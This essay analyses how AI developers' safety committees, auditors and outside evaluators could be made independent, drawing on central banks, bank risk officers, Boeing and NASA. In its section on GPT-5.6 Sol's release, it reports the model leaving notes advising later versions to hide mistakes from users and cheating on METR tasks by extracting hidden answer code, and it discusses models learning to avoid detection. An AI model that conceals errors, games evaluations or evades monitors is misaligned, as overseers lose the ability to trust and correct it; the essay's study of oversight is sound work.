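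Tallarita expects the opposite failure from guardians. According to Board Agenda, he thinks even creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. In his view, nobody has yet designed one that prevents "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for a company's slide from its social purpose towards profit. He thinks independence from investors isn't enough, because directors also need a positive reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. He would try to make safety profitable, and he expects governments will eventually have to take over the problem.

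OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits both accounts, because the directors damaged their own cause and people with money at stake then reversed the firing of Sam Altman. Later evidence fits Tallarita's account better. No AI safety body is known to have blocked a release its firm badly wanted, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. Overseers doing too little looks like the more common problem, though it is still worth planning for ones who do too much.

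A slower right of dismissal might reduce both dangers. A large majority of investors could be allowed to dismiss the guardians, but only with a year's notice and without the power to reverse any refusal the guardians had already made. Investors could then remove a board that had strayed from its purpose, as they might have wished to at Ben & Jerry's, but couldn't use the threat of dismissal to get their way on next month's launch. They would object, with some reason, that a year of bad refusals could ruin a company at the frontier. A firm could let them appeal to a neutral arbitrator on whether a refusal fell within the guardians' mandate, though not on whether it was wise.

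### What the law adds

A law can protect an overseer even when no interest group does. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it, but the developer chooses those practices. It can therefore comply by naming a manager whom the chief executive can dismiss at any time.

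SB 53 gives more specific protection to whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The report can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports, give the employee monthly updates on the inquiry, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This gives directors a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. The law doesn't obviously protect employees who talk to outside evaluators, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed said their former colleagues were now afraid to do so.

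New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees there depend mainly on the state's general labour law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a supporter of independent verification, lists Illinois alongside California and New York as a state with a transparency law. It objects that such laws leave developers to assess their own work.

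The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the strongest provisions on independence. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined to in 2025. Signatories promise to make named people or bodies responsible for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and to give them enough staff, money, information and computing power to do it. They also promise to give staff who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives to discourage biased assessments and excessive risk-taking.

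These provisions would support an overseer who complained of having no budget or of losing a bonus after an unwelcome report. But neither the EU nor the two states require that overseers be removable only for cause, serve fixed terms, or be appointed by someone outside the firm. A legislature could add such rules without deciding how safe a model must be. The simplest would require a developer to tell a regulator its reasons before dismissing the person in charge of safety.

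### Who picks the auditors?

An outside auditor may depend on the company for next year's contract, even though it doesn't depend on the chief executive for promotion. Several American proposals would have governments license private auditors, known as independent verification organizations, to check whether developers meet safety goals. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of these organizations, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A similar bill in California, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this year.

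The case for private auditors is that they may understand AI better than a government agency and can update their standards faster. LawAI objects that developers would usually choose and pay them. Nguyen and colleagues compare such arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that drug companies don't get the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. But drug companies also can't take a disappointing result to a rival regulator, whereas developers that choose their own auditors might be able to switch to another one.

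Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. Refusing to approve a model could lose it the contract, and with it $50 million. If the model has a 3% risk of an accident that would cost the auditor $500 million in lawsuits and lost business, approval costs it $15 million on average. An auditor that cared only about its own finances would approve. The threat of losing its licence for careless work might change its decision, but only if the government could recognise careless work before an accident.

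LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that had promised to cover $2 billion of damage would expect to pay $60 million on the 3% model and $10 million on one with a 0.5% risk. It would therefore have a reason to find out which model it was insuring, and to charge more or demand better safeguards if the risk was higher. A developer could still shop around, but an insurer that won its business by assessing the risk carelessly would have to cover any resulting losses. In a separate essay, LawAI adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fire prevention than any one homeowner does. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

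Insurers could also become the defenders that Posen thought an independent institution needs, since they would lose money from accidents as bankers do from inflation. But many are now trying to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they lack the records of past losses needed to set prices, and it proposes a national database of AI incidents. Insurers that have excluded AI accidents have no reason to prevent them, much as Posen thought banks in countries with very high inflation had adapted to rising prices and stopped opposing them.

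Insurance also works worst for the largest disasters. An insurer with a $2 billion limit pays the same whether an accident does $2 billion of damage or $50 billion, so it has no reason to care about the difference. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a public backstop for losses too large for private insurers, like the one for nuclear power. This might persuade insurers to enter the market, but taxpayers would then bear the part of the risk that most needs oversight.

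A simpler change would be to let developers pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Each could pay into a common fund, and a public authority would use it to pay auditors whom it assigns for fixed periods. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by allowing no industry funding for the standards that define a safe model, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. They would also tie each company's funding to guaranteed access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad report.

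## What authority and information does an overseer need?

An overseer with a secure post can still end up approving whatever managers propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

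### A veto without influence

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager, both try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise the probability by working harder. If the principal finds out, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent does, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because picking blindly could land her with something much worse. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can expect

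EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is what the principal's favourite project is worth to her, and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. The second term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority, even though she could legally overrule him.

Giving a safety committee a veto over more decisions doesn't increase its influence unless it also gets more time or staff. Suppose a committee has four part-time members who each give it 50 hours a year, and properly investigating one decision takes 40 hours. If managers bring it 50 decisions a year, it can investigate only five and will approve the rest on trust.

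Urgency has a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the shorter a product's useful life, the sooner the principal stops investigating and accepts the proposal. They note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A committee that first hears about an AI model in launch week is in much the same position. A manager with a doubtful project may gain by presenting it late, although the lateness could make the committee suspicious.

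Close supervision also has a drawback, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. This doesn't apply when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and there more checking improves behaviour. Checking whether staff switched on the monitors during a test is a case of this kind. Deciding how to test a capability nobody has seen before is more like looking for a good project, and a committee that tries to make all of these decisions itself may get less help from the people who know most.

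Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal who knows nothing would rather accept the agent's proposal than do nothing. A committee worried about catastrophe might prefer to refuse. They also consider a case in which one project is harmful, and the principal withholds approval until the agent gives her evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. This gives even an uninformed committee some real authority, as long as it can check the evidence. A developer's safety case could provide such evidence, though the evidence about a new model rarely rules out serious harm.

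Outsiders who want to measure real authority could count how often a committee overrules managers, but they would miss the proposals that managers never make because they expect a refusal. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whom people in the organisation try to win over. At an AI developer, that might be the person whose doubts the launch team tries to settle first.

### Decisions worth controlling

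Release is the obvious decision for an overseer to control, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier call it a decisive moment in *How to design an AI ethics board*. But much can go wrong before release, as in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal use and external release, with different precautions for each.

Imposing conditions costs the firm least before it has spent money on a large training run. But the committee also knows least about the danger then, because the model doesn't exist yet. It could approve the run in stages, with a pause for tests at each stage, and require the firm to secure the model against theft before the first stage.

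Once a model works, staff may use it to write code and run experiments long before any customer sees it. A committee can't approve every task, but it can decide when staff may first use the model and which company systems the model may access.

Contracts matter because they can make a later refusal more expensive. If the sales team has promised a government department a new model by March, a committee that rejects the model in February is also asking the company to break a contract. Schuett and colleagues say an ethics board might also advise on military partnerships and on fundraising, since new investors who care mostly about profit can gradually change what a company does. They also mention research publications, which others can misuse even if the company never releases a model.

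The committee also needs some control over changes to the safety policy, because otherwise the firm could rewrite the policy instead of breaking it. The firm should be able to tighten the policy quickly, but a change that loosens it could require the committee's approval and take effect only after six months, when the model that prompted the change would probably no longer be new. Kydland and Prescott suggested a similar delay for changes to monetary rules.

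### When the committee has not answered

Suppose managers must tell the committee about a planned release and can go ahead unless it objects within ten days. Under a stricter rule, they can't go ahead until it approves. The committee can refuse under either rule, but the outcomes differ when it hasn't decided because it is busy, confused or waiting for a test result. If the test takes three weeks, managers can release the model under the first rule before the result arrives.

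Requiring the committee's approval also gives managers a reason to answer its questions quickly, and even to support its request for more staff, because unanswered questions delay the launch. If silence counts as consent, leaving questions unanswered instead helps the launch go ahead.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent needs no approval but the principal can stop the project later at some cost. Suppose it costs 5 to withdraw a model that customers already use. If a committee then discovers a fault, it will withdraw the model if the fault would cause a loss of 8 but not if it would cause a loss of 3, although it would have stopped the launch for either.

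Requiring approval for everything would overload the committee and might teach it to approve things by habit. It makes more sense to save the strict rule for decisions that are hard to reverse:

| Decision | If the committee has not answered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start an unusually large training run | Wait | Spending makes later refusals harder |
| Let staff use a new model for the first time | Wait | The model may act on company systems |
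| Extend an approved internal use | Go ahead | The firm can usually stop it |
| Sell access to a much more capable model | Wait | Withdrawal is expensive |
| Publish a model's weights | Wait | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Make a small update to a released model | Go ahead | The firm can restore the old version |
| Promise a customer an unreleased model | Wait | The promise weakens a later refusal |
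| Loosen the safety policy | Wait | It affects every later decision |
| Tighten the safety policy | Go ahead | Delay would only prolong the risk |

### Overruling the committee at a price

Rogoff's conservative central banker does the most harm after a very large shock, when she lets too many jobs disappear to limit inflation. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule the central banker but face a penalty for doing so. The government would then use this override only when the stakes were high enough.

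In the earlier inflation example, people expected inflation of 0.5 under an appointee who minded inflation twice as much as society did. Suppose the government can overrule her by accepting a penalty equivalent to a loss of 1. In a year without shocks, it would gain only 0.125 by overruling her, so it leaves her alone. After a typical bad shock of −2, it would gain about 0.7, still less than the penalty. After an extreme shock of −6, she would choose inflation of 2.5 and the government would prefer 3.75. It would then gain about 3.1 by overruling her, well above the penalty.

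She can foresee this, so she raises inflation herself to about 3.04, just enough that the government would no longer gain by overruling her. These figures ignore a small rise in expected inflation. The government gets more flexibility in a crisis and may never have to use the override.

The same idea can correct an overseer who is too cautious about AI. In the earlier example, a release was worth 10 and the firm bore 200 of the 1,000 in harm from an accident. Society would benefit from a release if the risk of an accident, p, was below 1%, but an overseer who counted harm three times would approve it only below 0.33%. If overruling her costs the firm 8, the firm gains from doing so only when 10 − 200p is more than 8, which means a risk below 1%. The firm would therefore overrule exactly the refusals that were bad for society, so the overseer would gain nothing by refusing those models.

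The cost of overruling a refusal has to be 8 because the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, so it must give up four-fifths of its gain of 10 for its choice to match society's. More generally, if a release is worth V and the firm bears a share s of the harm, the right cost is (1 − s)V. A fixed fee is therefore too low for more valuable releases. If a release is worth 30, a firm facing a fee of 8 would overrule refusals at any risk below 11%, although the release benefits society only if the risk is below 3%.

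Nobody can calculate such a fee for a real model, and the firm would have a reason to understate what the release was worth. A compulsory delay adjusts better to the release's value, because the firm usually loses more from each week of waiting when the model is more valuable. Alternatively, the firm could pay no fee but accept liability for all the harm of the kind the overseer had warned about. It would then face the whole 1,000 and stop at 1%, as society would. But a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so it may make sense to require a delay as well.

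An AI developer could let its board overrule the safety committee, but only under strict conditions. If the committee refused a model in writing, two-thirds of the company's directors might have to vote to overrule it, each by name. The company would publish the refusal and its reply that day, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. It would then wait 30 days before going ahead, accept liability for the harm the committee had described, and let the committee's members keep their posts. Overruling the committee could be worthwhile if, for example, criminals were attacking hospitals with a rival's model and the refused model was the best defence.

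Publication would further discourage the company from overriding the committee, because recruits, customers and regulators would all learn that it had done so. It would also give outsiders some of the evidence they now lack about the company's caution. But the committee might soften its refusals to avoid a public fight, or managers might persuade it to call each refusal a request for more information. A rule that counts every delay of more than a month as a refusal would make it harder to disguise refusals in this way.

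Charging managers to overrule a safety committee tests how strongly they believe they are right, not whether they are. Managers who sincerely think a 3% risk is only 0.5% will pay to overrule a sensible committee. Overrides are therefore better suited to decisions where a mistake would be expensive than to those where it would be irreversible. Managers should probably have no way to override a committee that blocks publication of a dangerous model's weights.

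### The board's own sources

A committee needs to know whether it can trust what managers tell it. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team of auditors who work inside the developer, independently of senior management, and report directly to the board. The company's chief risk officer would tell directors how dangerous a model was, and the head of internal audit would tell them how reliable that assessment was. Schuett gives the example of a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch, and who plays down the risks to part-time directors as a result.

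Internal auditors mostly check the company's procedures, and some of those checks need little AI expertise. An auditor who asked OpenAI each week for proof that its monitors were on might have noticed the monitoring gap that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Internal auditors also work at the company year-round and may see material the company would not show outsiders.

Most public companies have internal audit teams, and the EU requires banks to have them, but in 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appeared to have none. In a survey of 51 experts that Schuett cites, 86% thought AI developers should have them. He admits there is little evidence of how well internal audit works, and that it adds cost and friction. Auditors trained on financial controls would also need help from technical colleagues to recognise a badly designed test.

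In the 2024 procedure that Caputo described, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, decided which concerns reached the leadership and the board. It isn't clear whether the chief executive still chooses the group's members. The committee could depend less on the group by appointing one of the group's members and receiving the test results, with any dissenting opinions, at the same time as the group.

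To interpret the results, the committee would need staff who can rerun a test, and computing power it doesn't have to request from the team planning the launch. It would also need its own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company when the two disagree about whether a military contract is a safety matter.

Staff need time as well as access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves disclosed these problems.

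Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to catch mistakes. The committee's staff should therefore check a sample of the company's work and leave the company responsible for all of it.

Employees can tell the committee about things that do not appear in any test or report. Schuett and colleagues describe an engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose boss threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer could tell an independent committee inside the company without revealing dangerous details to the press. But employees have to know that the channel exists and trust it, and at least one member must have experience handling such reports, which Schuett and colleagues consider delicate because mistakes could make things worse. An inbox that company administrators can read would not be confidential. Laws such as California's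 can protect employees who report problems, but someone still has to understand the report and act on it.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then published principles for outside assessors, including that they should give a company time to fix problems before publishing them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. ITPro quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

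The terms differ considerably between the groups. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI is to provide relevant code, training results and intermediate versions of models. It may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but not because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

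Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read models' raw reasoning and study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they can't publish results about these internal models. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for the computing, and Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee.

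That direct route may be the most useful part of the four agreements for the committee, because it gives part-time directors an expert report that executives haven't edited and that includes findings the public can't see.

METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI conceded that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought Goodfire's work looked more like contracting than assessment.

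OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, but both can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. This improves on a review in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

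Critics object most to the limits on talking with staff. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who fears the company is unlikely to accept that. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

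Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and an assessor might later work for a rival. But the access assessors got is clearly less than Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access. METR had argued in October that evaluators should ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. thezvi pointed out that none of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is the main thing an internal auditor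 would do.

By 4 December, Apollo was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, a report that finds no problem will be weak evidence that there isn't one.

Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman did. It is unclear how far it has carried out that promise. METR published an assessment in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so outsiders are examining some of its work. That doesn't establish that any of them have employee-level access to the company's systems, and no one can judge the promise until its terms are published.

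### One release, from first test to decision

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a useful example of how information moves from the first tests towards decision-makers, because an outside evaluator described its part in detail. The steps inside OpenAI are less certain, so this account bases them on the 2024 procedure.

The first warnings came from the model's behaviour. UA.News reports that during training it began leaving instructions that advised later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users. Evidence like this has to be found among enormous numbers of transcripts, and the company will miss it if nobody reads the right ones or if the monitors are off.

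Someone also has to decide how to score the model's behaviour. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. If a slide had given directors only the 11-hour estimate, they would not have learned from it that the model cheated or that METR doubted the result.

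Outside testers also depend on what the company gives them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims. For this model, METR could question the model and read its raw reasoning, but it relied on OpenAI for a questionnaire, other test scores and accounts of incidents inside the company. METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical level for AI self-improvement.

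METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported the model's open misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A director who saw only a falling count of incidents could easily conclude that there was less to worry about.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before METR could publish it. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

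Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group would next have decided which concerns to pass to the leadership, and the leadership would have briefed the committee. Each summary is shorter than the last, and doubts are easier to leave out than scores. The public doesn't know what the committee saw before the release or how long it had to consider it.

If a serious concern has to pass through five people or groups to reach the committee, and each passes it on 80% of the time, the committee will hear about it only about a third of the time, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Adding a separate route, such as an assessor's unredacted report or a call from an engineer, would raise that to about two-thirds, even if that route worked only half the time.

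## How has independent oversight fared in central banks and other industries?

AI developers' safety bodies are too new to have much of a record. Central banks, commercial banks, Boeing, NASA, nuclear plants and Meta have had independent overseers for longer, and researchers and investigators have studied how much difference those overseers made.

### Central banks and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians had more control over the central bank. The paper found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This result is more favorable to independence than Rogoff's theory, which predicts that a conservative central banker will lower inflation but let employment swing more. Perhaps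 the swings were too small to detect in 16 countries.

Researchers must turn a central bank's legal charter into a number before they can make such a comparison. One well-known index uses eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the governor's term is longer than five years and whether the government must approve monetary policy. The Federal Reserve scores five. Eijffinger and de Haan report in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that even indexes derived from the same earlier index give some central banks strikingly different scores.

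The components of these indexes are more informative for AI than the totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) reviewed the early studies and found that shielding the governing board from politics had a negligible effect on inflation. A central bank's power to refuse to lend to the government mattered most, and a legal duty to put stable prices first also seemed to help. The review noted that this pattern tended to be overlooked in the studies themselves. If the same is true of AI, secure terms for overseers will achieve little unless they can also refuse something the firm needs.

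It is hard to establish that central bank independence causes low inflation. In the 1970s inflation averaged 4.9% in West Germany, which had one of the most independent central banks, and 12.5% in Italy. But many German families remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have insisted on low inflation however independent their central bank was. Posen's argument about bankers is similar: a group that hates inflation can produce both an independent central bank and stable prices. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the data mixed years of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which central banks behave quite differently.

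The link between central bank independence and low inflation looks weaker in later studies. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 of them and found significant publication bias, so the published results showed a stronger effect than the full set would have. They still found an effect after correcting for it.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu et al., 2008) found that giving a central bank more independence lowered inflation only in countries with moderate constraints on politicians. Where constraints were strong, there was probably little left to fix, and where they were weak, politicians could ignore the new law. The paper also found signs that government spending tended to rise where reform reduced inflation. Politicians apparently turned to spending to please people when they could no longer use monetary policy. An AI developer whose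 committee blocks a public release might similarly use the model more internally, or sell it privately to a few large customers.

Central bank reforms also take effect slowly. Romelli (2025) studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline. They worked better in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms.

### When politicians choose the governor

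A government can undermine a central bank's independence without changing the law, by replacing its governor. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) used news reports to assess 132 changes of governor in 28 countries between 2000 and 2024, and judged that 50 of them (38%) had political motives. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the rest.

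Inflation was higher and less stable under the central bank governors who were political appointees, and forecasters expected those governors to respond less to it. People expected long-run inflation to exceed the official target by about one percentage point in countries where most changes of governor were political, and by more than two points where nearly all were. A central bank's formal independence had no visible relationship with either the share of political changes or how far expected inflation exceeded the target.

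The three economists also found that after each announcement, interest rates fell, inflation rose, and growth picked up for a while, which is the temptation Kydland and Prescott described. Long-run inflation expectations rose only when the new governor also had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. When politicians forced out a governor but chose a conventional successor, the damage was milder.

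Governments may be more likely to replace a governor when the economy is already in trouble, which would make new governors look worse than they are. Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries with similar recent trends to reduce this problem, but they couldn't adjust for troubles that only the government knew about. They also relied on judgement to classify changes of governor as political or routine. Even so, their results suggest that outsiders should watch who leaves an AI safety body, how early they leave and who replaces them at least as closely as they read its charter.

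### Risk officers in banks

A commercial bank's chief risk officer has much the same job as a safety overseer. The officer is supposed to stop colleagues from making bets that are profitable now but could ruin the bank later.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how powerful the risk management function was at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. The index rises if the bank has a risk officer, if that officer is a senior executive and well paid compared with the chief executive, and if the directors who oversee risk know finance and meet often. Banks with a high score in 2006 had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses on their shares in 2007 and 2008. The published version (2013) extended the comparison to 1995–2010 and found that banks that scored higher one year tended to have smaller extreme losses and higher profits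 the next.

The reporting line may matter too. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 American banks. During the crisis, shareholders lost less at banks where the risk officer reported directly to the board than at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. They also found that ordinary signs of good governance, such as an independent board, didn't help and were sometimes associated with worse results, perhaps because an independent board still represents shareholders, who may have wanted the bank to take risks. The study measured shareholders' returns, so it shows little about losses that fell on taxpayers.

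*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) looks for careless lending by comparing subprime mortgages to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Lenders could sell the loans above that line to investors more easily, so they had less reason to check those borrowers, and the loans went bad more often than they should have. The gap was smaller at lenders that paid their risk manager well relative to other top executives. More heavily regulated lenders, however, made worse loans.

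These studies all compare banks that chose their own arrangements. A cautious bank might pay its risk officer well and also avoid bad loans, even if the officer had no influence on its lending. Suppose half of all banks are careful and have a 10% chance of a disastrous loss, the careless half have a 30% chance, and risk officers don't change these odds. If 80% of careful banks and 20% of careless ones appoint a strong risk officer, 14% of banks with strong officers will have a disastrous loss, compared with 26% of the others, which would make the officers look very effective.

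The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, led to rules that required listed banks with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change under the law with large banks that already had these overseers. Risk fell at both kinds of bank after the law, but no further at those that had to add a committee. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold were no safer than banks just below it.

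At the banks that had to appoint a risk officer, risk was higher than the comparison predicted, by 23% of the typical bank's risk. This is weak evidence that risk officers do harm, because it comes from only four banks. Even the committee result depends on only 14 banks that the law forced to change. The banks in the comparison group had also suffered more in the crisis, so they had further to recover.

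Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. Banks may have complied by appointing people with no real power, or closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less of it and others to take more. They also cite the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, who found that banks traded more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. The sociologists attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks because somebody else is now responsible for safety. Engineers at an AI developer could easily feel the same about a safety committee.

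The Dodd-Frank results don't refute Ellul and Yerramilli, because the two studies measured different things. The law required banks to have a risk committee and a risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index measured how senior, well paid and active they were. A legislator could reasonably conclude that requiring the job title alone is pointless. It is unclear whether forcing a careless bank to have a powerful risk officer would work any better.

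### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's engineers certify parts on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to the agency. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

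Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. He considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew of the test but didn't tell the regulator.

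The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the MAX was going through certification. Of the engineers who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and perceived pressure isn't always improper. But engineers who fear the consequences of reporting pressure are less useful as overseers, even if their fear is mistaken.

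In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the right to approve the individual engineers, made it illegal for managers to interfere with them, and told the agency to assign them advisers of its own. When the FAA interviewed 32 of these engineers in 2021, about a third still described pressure or obstacles to speaking openly. The FAA spoke to a small fraction of them and asked different questions from Boeing's, so the two figures don't show whether things had improved.

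In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised the unit and changed its engineers' reporting line, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against them. But managers whose requests the engineers might have to refuse could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations. In one, according to the agency, an employee pressed a certifying engineer to approve a 737 MAX that the engineer thought didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. A fine of that size is trivial for Boeing, but the FAA also had a stronger sanction, which was to withdraw the company's authority to certify its own aircraft. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft,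 and it began to return part of that authority only in September 2025.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove it was safe.

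NASA's safety staff were funded by the programme they were checking, and they said little in the crucial meetings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and all exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

One of the board's models was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which the Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, the manager who has to deliver a submarine can choose only among options that separate engineers have approved. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. This record is impressive, although submarine design also improved greatly over those years and the Navy never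 ran a fleet without SUBSAFE for comparison.

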